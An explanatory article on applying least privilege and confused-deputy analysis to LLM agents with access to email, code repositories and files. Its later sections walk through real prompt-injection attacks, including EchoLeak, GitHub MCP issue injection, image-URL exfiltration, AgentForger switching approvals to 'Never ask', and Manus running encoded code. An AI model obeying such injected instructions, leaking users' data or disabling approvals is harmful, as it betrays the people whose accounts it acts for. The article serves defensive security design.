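# Least privilege for language-model agents with access to email, code and files

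## What happens when a language model is given access to someone's accounts?

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, software outside the model carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Companies and individuals now connect agents to email accounts, code repositories and file stores, with permission to act on the owner's behalf, which security engineers call delegated access. Least privilege, a much older rule of computer security, holds that a program should have only the permissions its present task needs. The rule matters for agents because text that the model reads, including text from strangers, can change which actions the model proposes.

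Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data sources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of those tools take actions.

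### One turn of the loop

Suppose Ruth, who runs a small software company, has set up an assistant that can read and send her mail, push changes to her code repository and open her documents folder. She asks it whether her accountant has replied about the tax return.

The assistant's software sends her question to the model with a list of the available tools, including each tool's name, description and arguments. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that might name the mail-search tool and give the accountant's name as the argument. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes for Claude models, each call also carries an identifier so that the software can match the result to the request. No search has taken place yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own; either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers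 must perform the operation.

The software then fetches the credential for Ruth's mail account, a secret token that the mail service accepts as proof of permission, and sends it with the request. The mail service checks the token and returns the matching messages. The software adds them to the conversation, and the model either answers Ruth or proposes another call.

After a language model receives the result of a tool call, it often proposes another call. In a worked example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather without naming a place. The model first requests the user's location. The developer's code runs that function and returns "San Francisco, CA", which the model then uses as the argument of a second call to request the weather. Agents would be of little use without this kind of chaining, but it also gives whoever writes the content of a tool result some influence over the next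 call.

The software holds the credential, while the model handles tool names, arguments and results. In a well-built system the token never enters the model's text, so an attacker cannot talk the model into revealing it. An attacker can still misuse the token by influencing which calls the model proposes, because the software attaches Ruth's token to each one. The simplest sort of credential is an API key, a fixed secret string, and the service can verify only that the caller has it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the service therefore cannot tell a legitimate call from one that an attacker caused.

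They trace the difficulty to a separation of roles. Ruth asked for the task, the model chose the action, the software holds the credential and the mail service receives the request. These can be four separate parties. The model, the software or the mail service could each check whether the call is proper, but the model is a poor choice because hostile text can steer it, even though it may well decline a suspicious request. Surapani and colleagues want designers to treat the model's output as something to authorize, never as the authorization itself.

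That leaves software outside the model to check whether a tool call is authorized. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, a draft standard by Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), describes three places for this check: the agent's own software before it sends the call, a gateway between the agent and the services, or the server that offers the tool. Even if the agent's software checks the call, the server must still do its own check, because it may have no reason to trust that software.

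### Why the model cannot be the guard

Prompt injection is text in material the model reads that causes it to do what an attacker wants. The term dates from 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its hidden instructions by typing a request.

The threat to Ruth is the indirect form, in which an attacker with no access to the system writes something that the system will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data to judge, but the model may follow the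 hidden sentence as an instruction.

Many engineers see this as an old problem, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for decades attackers have typed fragments of it into web forms. Careless programs pasted those fragments into their own queries, and the database ran them. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection because the program sends the database the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command.

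David C argues that no such cure is available for language models. A database engine distinguishes commands from values, but a language model receives one sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which it processes text) and predicts the next token from all of them. Ruth's request, the developer's instructions and the stranger's email all arrive in that sequence. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse" and lists it as the primary mechanism behind indirect prompt injection.

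Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by training a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over text that merely looks like instructions, marking untrusted passages as data, or scanning incoming text for attacks. David C grants that such methods make an attack harder, but he is wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording a sentence. His carefully worded claim ("there's a good chance") that prompt injection may never have a complete fix is a judgement about how these models work, not a proof. Still, a designer deciding today what an assistant may access can't count on a complete fix.

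Users often want the agent to act on instructions in the data, which creates a further problem that better training would not obviously remove. If Ruth tells her assistant to deal with the routine requests in her inbox, it has to separate the requests she would approve from the ones she wouldn't, and the text of an email may not be enough to tell them apart.

David C concludes that anyone who connects a model to tools should assume a successful prompt injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker those tools directly, and should limit that harm with safeguards that do not themselves rely on a language model.

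### Three principles from 1975

The principles behind such safeguards date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper set out eight design principles for systems that control which programs may access which information. Saltzer and Schroeder offered these more as warnings than as laws, so a design that breaks one should be re-examined. Three of them recur in almost every proposal for securing agents.

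Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. It is meant to limit the damage when something goes wrong, whether by accident or on purpose. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to the military's "need to know" rule.

An ordinary program's job is fairly stable, so an administrator can work out its permissions once. Ruth's assistant has a different job every few minutes. Finding the accountant's reply requires only permission to read mail, but the assistant keeps all its other permissions while it looks. David C relays a strict version of least privilege that came out of an exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes text from that party. Under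 this rule the assistant would lose access to Ruth's folder the moment it opened a stranger's email. The rule is attractively simple, but it would prevent the assistant from doing much of what Ruth wanted it for, since much of her correspondence is with people who have no right to see her files.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that designers should be suspicious of shortcuts that reuse an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Agents do badly on the second point. When the assistant asks the mail service to send a message, the request bears Ruth's token and looks the same whether it was prompted by Ruth or by an email she has never seen.

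Under the third principle, fail-safe defaults, the system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that a mistake in a list of what is allowed tends to block something legitimate, so someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden lets something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Filters that search email for known attack phrases work from a list of what is forbidden.

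### Deciding and enforcing

Engineers commonly split the access check between two components. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a policy decision point as the component that computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point as the component that enforces those decisions when a request for a protected resource arrives. For an agent, a policy is the set of rules for allowing a tool call, refusing it or referring it to a person. The enforcement point intercepts each tool call, but the decision point can run elsewhere, so one set of rules can govern many tools.

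*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a finished standard, specifies how the enforcement point and the decision point communicate. The enforcement point sends a question that names a subject (who is asking), an action and a resource (what the action touches). The question can also include context, such as the time of day. The decision point returns true or false, and if it returns false, the enforcement point must block the request. If one question in a batch produces an error, the decision for that question is false, which is a fail-safe default.

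The draft from Tulshibagwale and Olivier shows how a tool call turns into such a question. An agent working for a user named Alice calls a tool that retrieves a customer's details, and supplies two arguments, a customer number and a case number. The enforcement point assembles the question as follows:

- the subject is Alice
- the action is the name of the tool
- the resource is the customer with that number
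- the context is the agent's identity and the case number

Alice's name and the agent's identity come from the access token, but the model writes the two numbers in the arguments. An injected instruction can therefore change the customer, but it can't make the call appear to come from another user, because the draft requires the token to supply at least part of the subject.

A single call may also need more than one permission. In another of the draft's examples, a tool copies a file, and the enforcement point has to check whether Alice may read the source and write to the destination.

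In a 2026 piece for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, Olivier describes the question as whether a particular agent, acting for a particular user, may call a particular tool with particular arguments. Scopes, the labels on a token that specify which kinds of operation it allows, are not enough to decide this. Per-call authorization means deciding whether to allow each call based on its actual arguments, and those decisions can only be as good as the policy behind them.

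### The contract email

Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to go through the morning's mail and handle anything routine. One message comes from an address she has never dealt with. The sender claims to be a client's lawyer and asks for a copy of the client's signed contract to be sent to an address he provides. The request is polite and the email contains no hidden text or malicious software, but the sender has no right to the contract.

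If the model complies, the assistant makes three tool calls: it reads the email, opens the contract in Ruth's folder, and sends the contract as an attachment to the outside address. Surapani and colleagues identify the inbox's two roles as the root of the problem. It is a resource that Ruth's permission protects, but it is also a place where anyone who knows her address can leave text for the model to read.

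The contract is only what this sender happened to ask for. On the worst-case assumption, each of the assistant's permissions is open to him.

| Permission | What Ruth wants it for | What it would let the attacker do |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Finding messages and summarising them | Search everything in her mailbox, including password resets and sign-in codes from other services |
| Send mail | Routine replies | Write to anyone in Ruth's name, and carry stolen material out as text or attachments |
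| Push to the code repository | Small fixes | Alter software that her colleagues and customers run, and carry material out if outsiders can read the repository |
| Open the document folder | Looking up terms and figures | Read any file in it, the contract included |

The permissions are more dangerous together than the rows suggest. An outsider gains nothing if the assistant can only read mail and open documents, because the text stays with the model until another call sends it elsewhere. Permission to send mail does limited harm if the assistant has nothing confidential to send, although a false message in Ruth's name could still harm her. Surapani and colleagues list the combination of a permitted read and a tool that transmits data as a separate threat. Ruth could remove the permission to send, but the assistant could then no longer answer mail, and data might still leave through the repository.

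Not every check would prevent this, either. Suppose an enforcement point in front of both tools checks whether Ruth may open the contract and whether she may send mail. The decision point correctly returns true both times, since the contract and the mail account are hers. To stop the third call, the policy would need a rule about this recipient, about this document leaving the company, or about whose idea the message was. Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

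## What is the confused-deputy problem, and does it describe a hijacked agent?

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an article about an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler kept in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

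The same directory held Tymshare's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the licence and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains why the compiler could not solve the problem by checking the file name. It could not refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse every file in SYSX either, because the directory did not yet have that name when the programmer wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. A rule against BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and somebody would have had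 to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

Hardy says the debugging code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when the engineers later granted the licence. To notice this, they would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. The operating system's rules for opening a file were little help. They contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them out, and each new clause that allowed something opened holes in programs that had been secure.

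### Ambient authority and the capability

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources. The customer lent it his permissions by running it, and Tymshare had given it the licence. It should have used the licence to write the statistics and the customer's permissions to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one it was using when it asked to open a file.

Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then have failed, as it should. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access, so Tymshare had to keep extending the change.

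In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro call the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". To open a file, a Unix program supplies the file's name but no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on whose account the program runs under. Ruth's assistant also has ambient authority, because the model names a document and the software attaches her token, whatever the reason for the request.

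Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The engineers would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer who may not write to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over, so nobody would need to check file names.

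Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system called KeyKOS on this principle. Writing about his own product, he reports that its designers had feared capabilities would take up most of the storage, but that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists.

### Can access lists solve the problem?

An access control list (ACL) is attached to a resource and records who may do what with it. Security students often learn that ACLs and capabilities are two ways of storing the same table, which has a row for each user and a column for each resource. An ACL is a column, and a user's capabilities are a row.

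Miller and colleagues reject this equivalence because the table leaves out how a program refers to a resource. An ACL lists who may use a resource, so a program needs a separate way to name it, such as a file name, which carries no permission. At Tymshare, the operating system combined a name supplied by the customer with permission supplied by the company. Miller and colleagues argue that no ACL system can make naming a resource inseparable from being allowed to use it, whereas a capability does so by design.

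Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009), an HP Laboratories report, argues that access control lists (ACLs) cannot make correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two parties, because the information they need is lost as messages pass from one party to the next. One of its examples is cross-site request forgery. In the classic form, someone who has signed in to her bank visits a malicious page, which makes her browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser attaches the cookie that proves she has signed in, so the bank treats the request as hers and has no record that a third party composed it.

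Examining the chain of callers behind a request may not recover the lost information. Van Kesteren (2009) quotes a message in which Close objects that a browser can tell callers apart only by the website they come from, so inspecting the chain is useless if widgets by several authors run in one page. The problem is even harder for a language model, because it receives Ruth's words and a stranger's in a single input.

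Alan Karp, another capability researcher, proposed a test in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019). Suppose Alice calls Bob's service and passes it the name of Carol's service. If Bob can't call Carol's service with Alice's permissions, the design is vulnerable because he has to use his own. Karp expects engineers to respond by letting Bob log in as Alice, which he says would grossly violate least privilege. Ruth's assistant works this way, acting as Ruth with all the access she has delegated to it, even for a small job.

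Most of these arguments come from people who build or advocate capability systems, and the arguments have met resistance. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy rejected *ACLs Don't*. Jerry Leichter, whom Frantz (2015) quotes on a cryptography mailing list, thought *Capability Myths Demolished* made excellent points but amounted to a polemic. He also thought it "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. Stachowiak (2009), writing from Apple during a debate over web standards, pointed out that showing that capabilities lack certain flaws does not settle how to design a security system.

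It seems hard to dispute the narrow claim that a system that records only who sent a request will sometimes decide wrongly when the decision depends on who prompted it. Designers can restore some of the missing information without rebuilding on capabilities. For example, the draft standard by Tulshibagwale and Olivier sends the decision point both the user's identity and the agent's. For Ruth's assistant, however, the missing information is who wrote an email, and neither identity reveals that.

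### Whose authority does the agent borrow?

Writing on agents often uses "confused deputy" for two different situations. Suppose a company gives its staff a shared assistant that can query the personnel database, and an employee who may not see salaries asks it to list them all. The assistant has access, so it answers. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a confused-deputy attack with this kind of case in mind. They write *R* for the set of permitted pairs, so that (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access *b*. The attack occurs when the agent accesses a target for which

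(*user*, *target*) ∉ *R* and (*agent*, *target*) ∈ *R*,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. In words, the agent may access the target and the user may not. Tymshare's compiler satisfies the condition, with the customer as the user and BILL as the target.

Software can test this condition without examining the model. The login identifies the employee, a permission table shows that she may not read salaries, and the software refuses the query. The necessary facts exist, though there may be practical obstacles to using them. Karp notes that in some settings, such as those under the US health-privacy law HIPAA, the deputy may not be entitled to know the requester's permissions.

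In the contract email, the authenticated user is Ruth, who is allowed to open the contract. The first half of the condition is false, so by this definition there is no confused-deputy attack, even if the assistant sends the contract to the stranger. Checking Ruth's permissions instead of the assistant's would not help.

| Case | Whose wish the program carries out | Does the user have access? | Does the program have access? | Condition met? |
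|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tymshare's compiler | The customer's | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared assistant and salaries | The employee's | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contract email | The stranger's | Yes | Yes | No |

Siu and colleagues classify cases like Ruth's as indirect prompt injection and give a separate condition for it. An instruction that led to the action must come from an unauthenticated source, and the action must fail to serve the user's task. They require both parts because people often want an agent to follow outside text. If Ruth asked for help with a recipe, the agent could follow "bake at 350°F" from an unauthenticated website because doing so would serve her task.

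The confused-deputy condition fits the contract email if the user in the formula is replaced by whoever wrote the instruction, since the stranger isn't allowed to open the contract but the assistant is. This matches David C's looser use of the term. But the substitution requires knowing that the stranger's text caused the call, and a login can't establish that, although it does identify who is asking for the salaries. Siu and colleagues represent the required knowledge as an "instruction attribution function", an idealized device that identifies which of the agent's inputs functioned as instructions. They say real systems can only approximate it.

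When Siu and colleagues combine everything into one formula, much depends on judging whether an action serves the task. An action counts as secure only if it serves the task and each instruction behind it either came from an authenticated source or led to an action that serves the task. The second requirement is redundant, because any action that meets the first also meets the second. In one of their own examples, a recipe website includes text telling the assistant which payment card to use, and the assistant buys the ingredients with that card. They count this as a violation even though the purchase serves the task, but the formula's source requirement would allow it. Ruth asked her assistant to handle anything routine, and a judge might well consider sending a contract to a client's lawyer routine. The formula would then have to rely on its remaining requirement, that data may flow only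 to permitted destinations.

Hardy's article also mentions a problem that is in some ways closer to Ruth's. A customer who runs a program gives it his own authority. Hardy calls this the tool of Trojan horses, which are programs that look useful but secretly work for someone else. Ruth likewise gives her authority to the assistant, but it had no hidden purpose when she installed it, and a message in her inbox later redirected it.

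### Who chooses the file?

Tymshare's compiler took a file name from the customer and passed it on unchanged. A programmer could have pointed to the line of code that applied the company's licence to that name. The stranger who writes to Ruth, by contrast, may not know what the contract file is called or where she keeps it. He describes what he wants, and the model searches the folder, selects a file and writes its name into the tool call.

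Capability researchers have argued over a similar puzzle. In the mailing-list thread *Is this a confused deputy?* (2025), Karp imagines that Alice keeps a file for each letter of the alphabet and adds each word to the files for the letters it contains. Bob runs a service that tells her which files to update. If Bob is malicious, he names a file unrelated to the word, and Alice overwrites it using her own permissions.

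The respondents disagreed about what to call this. Gernot Heiser considered Bob a malicious trustee, because Alice had chosen to rely on him. Raoul Duke argued that Alice was not a deputy, because she was acting for herself and not for someone else. Matt Rice suggested that it was the mirror image of a confused deputy. Karp replied that in both cases one party designates a file and another party writes to it. He proposed that Alice give Bob a capability for each file Bob is allowed to designate, and accept nothing else from him.

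Ruth's assistant is in Alice's position when it reads the mail and acts on what it finds. Under Karp's remedy, the assistant could act on a message using only the capabilities that the sender already held. The stranger holds none for the contract, so his request would fail. This is close to the rule from Willison and Bista and has the same drawback, because Ruth's clients hold no capabilities for her files either, so their requests for those files would also fail.

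Without that step, giving the model capabilities in place of file names would not stop the attack. Suppose Ruth's software gives it one capability for each document in the folder and another for sending mail. The stranger can't forge any of them, but he doesn't need to, because the model already holds the capability for the contract so that it can look up terms for Ruth. After reading his email, the model uses that capability together with the one for sending mail, both of them genuine and granted by Ruth.

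Miller and colleagues acknowledge that removing ambient authority only makes it possible to build a deputy that cannot be confused. The deputy must still keep each authority tied to its purpose. They give the example of a program that holds several keys and tries them all on every door, which is still at risk even though it can tell the keys apart. A programmer can meet this requirement in a compiler by writing one line that uses the statistics capability and another that uses the customer's, and nothing the customer types will swap them. A language model has no such lines and instead infers each capability's purpose from the text it reads, including the attacker's.

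Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved a related limit for ordinary programs in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They gave what they believe to be the first formal definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks, using a small formal programming language. Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, where ACLs offer no defence. They do not stop every attack, because an adversary can also designate a resource implicitly. For example, a deputy might hold capabilities for two of its own files and choose which to overwrite according to a number that the adversary supplies. The capability system does not block this attack, because the adversary does not have to supply a capability for either file.

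Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities prevent all confused-deputy attacks, but these make the programming language they studied useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where values came from gave the same guarantee with fewer restrictions. Their proofs do not cover language models. Still, when a model picks a file after reading an email, the email can influence that choice about as implicitly as any designation could.

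Capabilities can protect Ruth only if a part of the system that the stranger's text cannot influence chooses which ones apply. When she asks whether her accountant has replied, ordinary software could, before the model reads any messages, grant it only the capability to search those from the accountant. The model might still choose badly, but only among those messages. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, keeps such checks outside the model, though it uses the word "capabilities" to mean labels attached to data.

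Even a well-chosen capability limits only which resource the agent can reach. Mike Stay raised this objection to Karp's remedy. Bob could no longer send Alice to an unrelated file, but he could still have her put a word in the wrong file among those he was allowed to name. Similarly, permission to reply to the accountant doesn't restrict what the agent writes in the reply.

### The "inherently confusable" deputy

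David C rejects the comparison with SQL injection and prefers to think of prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem. But he argues that while designers can repair a classical confused deputy, with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

He also fears a wave of attacks like SQL injection as companies build language models into most of their applications. Security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites used databases and few were protected. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

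Hardy's case supports the first half of the argument, since two capabilities would have made the attack on the billing file impossible. The second half is convincing about the model but less so about the whole system. If the model never has access to the contract, no email can make it send the contract anywhere, and David C would presumably agree.

Capability researchers tend to blame the permissions rather than the deputy. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a thread that Miller opened in March 2026 with a chatbot's explanation of the term, Karp complained that people he works with on agent safety share the chatbot's misunderstandings. The main one is that the deputy has a bug, such as a failure to clean up its inputs. He defines the term in one line: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Karp was correcting a chatbot, not answering David C,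 but their views do conflict. On Karp's account, even a flawless deputy is vulnerable when permissions are ambient, so training the model to be harder to trick would not remove the cause.

Karp even says that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with this one. He is right that it doesn't prevent the confusion. If Ruth cut her assistant's access from the whole folder to the one contract, the stranger could still get the contract. But the stranger could no longer get anything else from the folder, and Ruth can limit the access without knowing how the model will respond to his email.

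## How have agents with real access been turned against their users?

Since 2025, security researchers have carried out attacks like the one on Ruth's contract against products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Most documented cases are demonstrations by researchers, who usually told the vendor before publishing. There is some evidence of criminals doing the same, but much less.

### An email to Copilot

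Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's own documents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, told Microsoft about an attack on Copilot called EchoLeak. According to the group's account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot could search the mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats on an employee's behalf. It could not send email, so an outsider who got text into it should have gained little.

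The attacker emailed the employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search could retrieve that email along with internal documents, and the model followed the instructions in the email. Its answer included an image whose web address contained the most sensitive information in the model's context. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, without a click, and the request sent the information to the attacker.

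Microsoft had three defences. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but it missed the email, which read like instructions to a human colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to Microsoft Teams, and a service there would fetch any outside address it received. That service resembles Tymshare's compiler more closely than the model does, because it used its place on the approved list, which the attacker lacked, to fetch an address the attacker chose.

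None of the three defences checked whether an email from outside the company should affect what Copilot did with the company's files. Ravia considers this the central fault. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said that it had affected no customers. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Copilot now strips those links and images from incoming outside content, according to *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025). The study also says that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Those options come closer to the missing rule, but they may cause Copilot to overlook messages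 that the employee wanted it to use.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* defines the "lethal trifecta" that makes such thefts possible as a system's access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three, even though it had no tool for sending anything. Writing about EchoLeak in June 2025, Willison said he had already seen attacks of this general kind in a dozen products.

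The trifecta is useful to designers because removing any one part prevents the theft. Designers can also use it to examine the whole system, which matters when every component works as intended. Willison was commenting on such a case, a demonstrated attack on the GitHub MCP server, the official connector between language models and the code-hosting site GitHub. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an attacker could use the server to obtain the contents of private repositories.

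According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the GitHub connector works through the user's own account, so an agent that uses it can read the user's private repositories as well as the public ones. The researchers put instructions in an issue, a bug report or request that anyone can file on a public repository. When the user's agent read the issue, it read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository, where anyone could see it.

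Nothing checked whether the agent was publishing what it had read from a private repository. A list of permitted tools would not have helped, because the user had approved every tool involved. If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to publish. The researchers told DevClass (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*) that the problem lay in the architecture, not in the server's code. They said developers could avoid it by reviewing each action, but suspected that many choose to "always allow".

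It is unclear whether GitHub changed anything in response. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, the developer akhilesharora found no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) and no vendor reply, and reports that a follow-up complaint from August 2025 went stale. This is weak evidence that GitHub did nothing, because the search may have missed a response and the page promotes the developer's own security tool. A vendor might plausibly respond slowly to a problem that no single line of its code causes.

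### Ways out that the designers had not counted

The ways to send data out are probably the hardest part of the trifecta for a designer to list. Superhuman, an email program, had an AI feature that summarised recent mail. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a demonstration in which one hostile email caused the feature to submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an attacker's Google Form. As with Copilot, the data was sent in the address of an image. Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which stores data sent in a request for an image. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

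In September 2026, Check Point Research (2026), the research arm of a security company, reported that messages could pass between ChatGPT accounts through an internal store of software packages. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment for one account. OpenAI had given the containers no direct internet access and prevented containers from different accounts from communicating with each other. But the containers sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let them all reach the store.

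TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes an attack that used a package store shared by containers from different accounts. Any container could attach notes to a package, and any other container could read them. The attacker first had to get a prompt or shared conversation into the victim's ChatGPT, directing it to the notes. ChatGPT then read further instructions from the store, carried them out using whatever services the victim had connected, and left the results in the store for the attacker to collect. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved the victim's Gmail data this way within one ordinary reply.

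No rule limited which account could read which notes. OpenAI shut down the store, and eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports that the channel was already gone by the time Check Point finished its report. The channel was the second way out of the supposedly isolated environment that Check Point had found within six months. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described a path from the same environment to the public internet.

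A laboratory study from eBay suggests that these leaks can be hard to notice. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) recorded network traffic while an agent summarised web pages containing hostile instructions. The agent sent out secret data in about 89% of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks a check on its final answer found nothing wrong. These rates are probably a poor guide to commercial products, because the agent used one small model and the researchers had placed the secret directly in its input. The finding about output checks applies more widely, since checking only the final answer can't reveal a request the agent made earlier.

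Lan and colleagues also found that restricting the agent to approved domains worked much better than adding warnings to its instructions. But Copilot and Superhuman both had such restrictions, and sending data to an approved domain is safe only if no service on it will forward or store data for a stranger.

### Orders that appear to come from the user

In the attacks on Copilot and GitHub, the model treated a stranger's text as an instruction. An attacker doesn't need the model to make that mistake if the software around the model accepts commands in the user's name.

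OpenAI's Workspace Agents lets employees build agents by describing them in ordinary language. The agents can use services such as Outlook, Gmail, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule. Zenity Labs, a security company, discovered that the page for building agents would take instructions from a link and carry them out as soon as the page opened. An attacker only needed the victim to click the link once, provided the victim was signed in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service. Zenity named the attack AgentForger.

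The builder created an agent and attached the victim's existing connections, so no new consent screen appeared. It changed the Outlook setting for sensitive actions from "Always ask" to "Never ask", published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent looked for emails from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and emailed back the results.

Zenity Labs then gave this agent a series of tasks. The agent mapped the company's staff and projects, found a confidential term sheet for an acquisition and a file of employees' pay, and collected passwords that people had posted in Slack. It also sent colleagues a Teams message from the victim's account with a link to a fake login page. Each connection on its own would have exposed less. The agent searched mail, files and chats together and sorted what it found, so the attacker didn't have to work out which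 files mattered, as someone who steals a mailbox must.

Zenity attributes the attack to two missing checks. The page did not confirm that the user had written the instructions, which makes the attack similar to cross-site request forgery. The builder also let those instructions turn off the approvals meant to restrain them. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. This fix addresses the first missing check, but it does not by itself stop instructions that arrive by another route from changing the approval settings.

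Zenity says that AgentForger has all three parts of the trifecta, with the link as the untrusted input. This is true in a sense, but the software submitted the attacker's text as if the victim had typed it. That matters for defence, because even a model that could perfectly tell the user's instructions from everyone else's would still have built the agent.

Attackers could exploit a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, without even getting their own words to the model. An earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, had let other extensions give Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar. *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Manifold Security showed that another extension could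 still start those tasks by faking a click, because Claude's extension did not check whether a person or a script had clicked.

The attacker needs an extension in the victim's browser that can already run scripts on Claude's website, which is a substantial requirement. By default, the user must also approve the task before Claude reads anything, but users who had turned on "Act without asking" did not have this protection. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July. Its earlier fix still reduced the danger by limiting attackers to a choice of nine tasks, so they could do much less than if they wrote their own.

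### Harm without a leak

The trifecta describes theft of data. An agent that can change things can do harm when no data leaves at all.

Manus is a general-purpose agent that users can connect to Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* recounts how Salt Labs, a security research group, sent it an email with hidden instructions. Manus identified the instructions as malicious and warned the owner, but Salt Labs concluded from the response that Manus had been trying to follow them when a safeguard interrupted it. The researchers then sent harmless test code in an obscure encoding. Manus ran the code on the server while decoding it, and warned the owner only afterwards.

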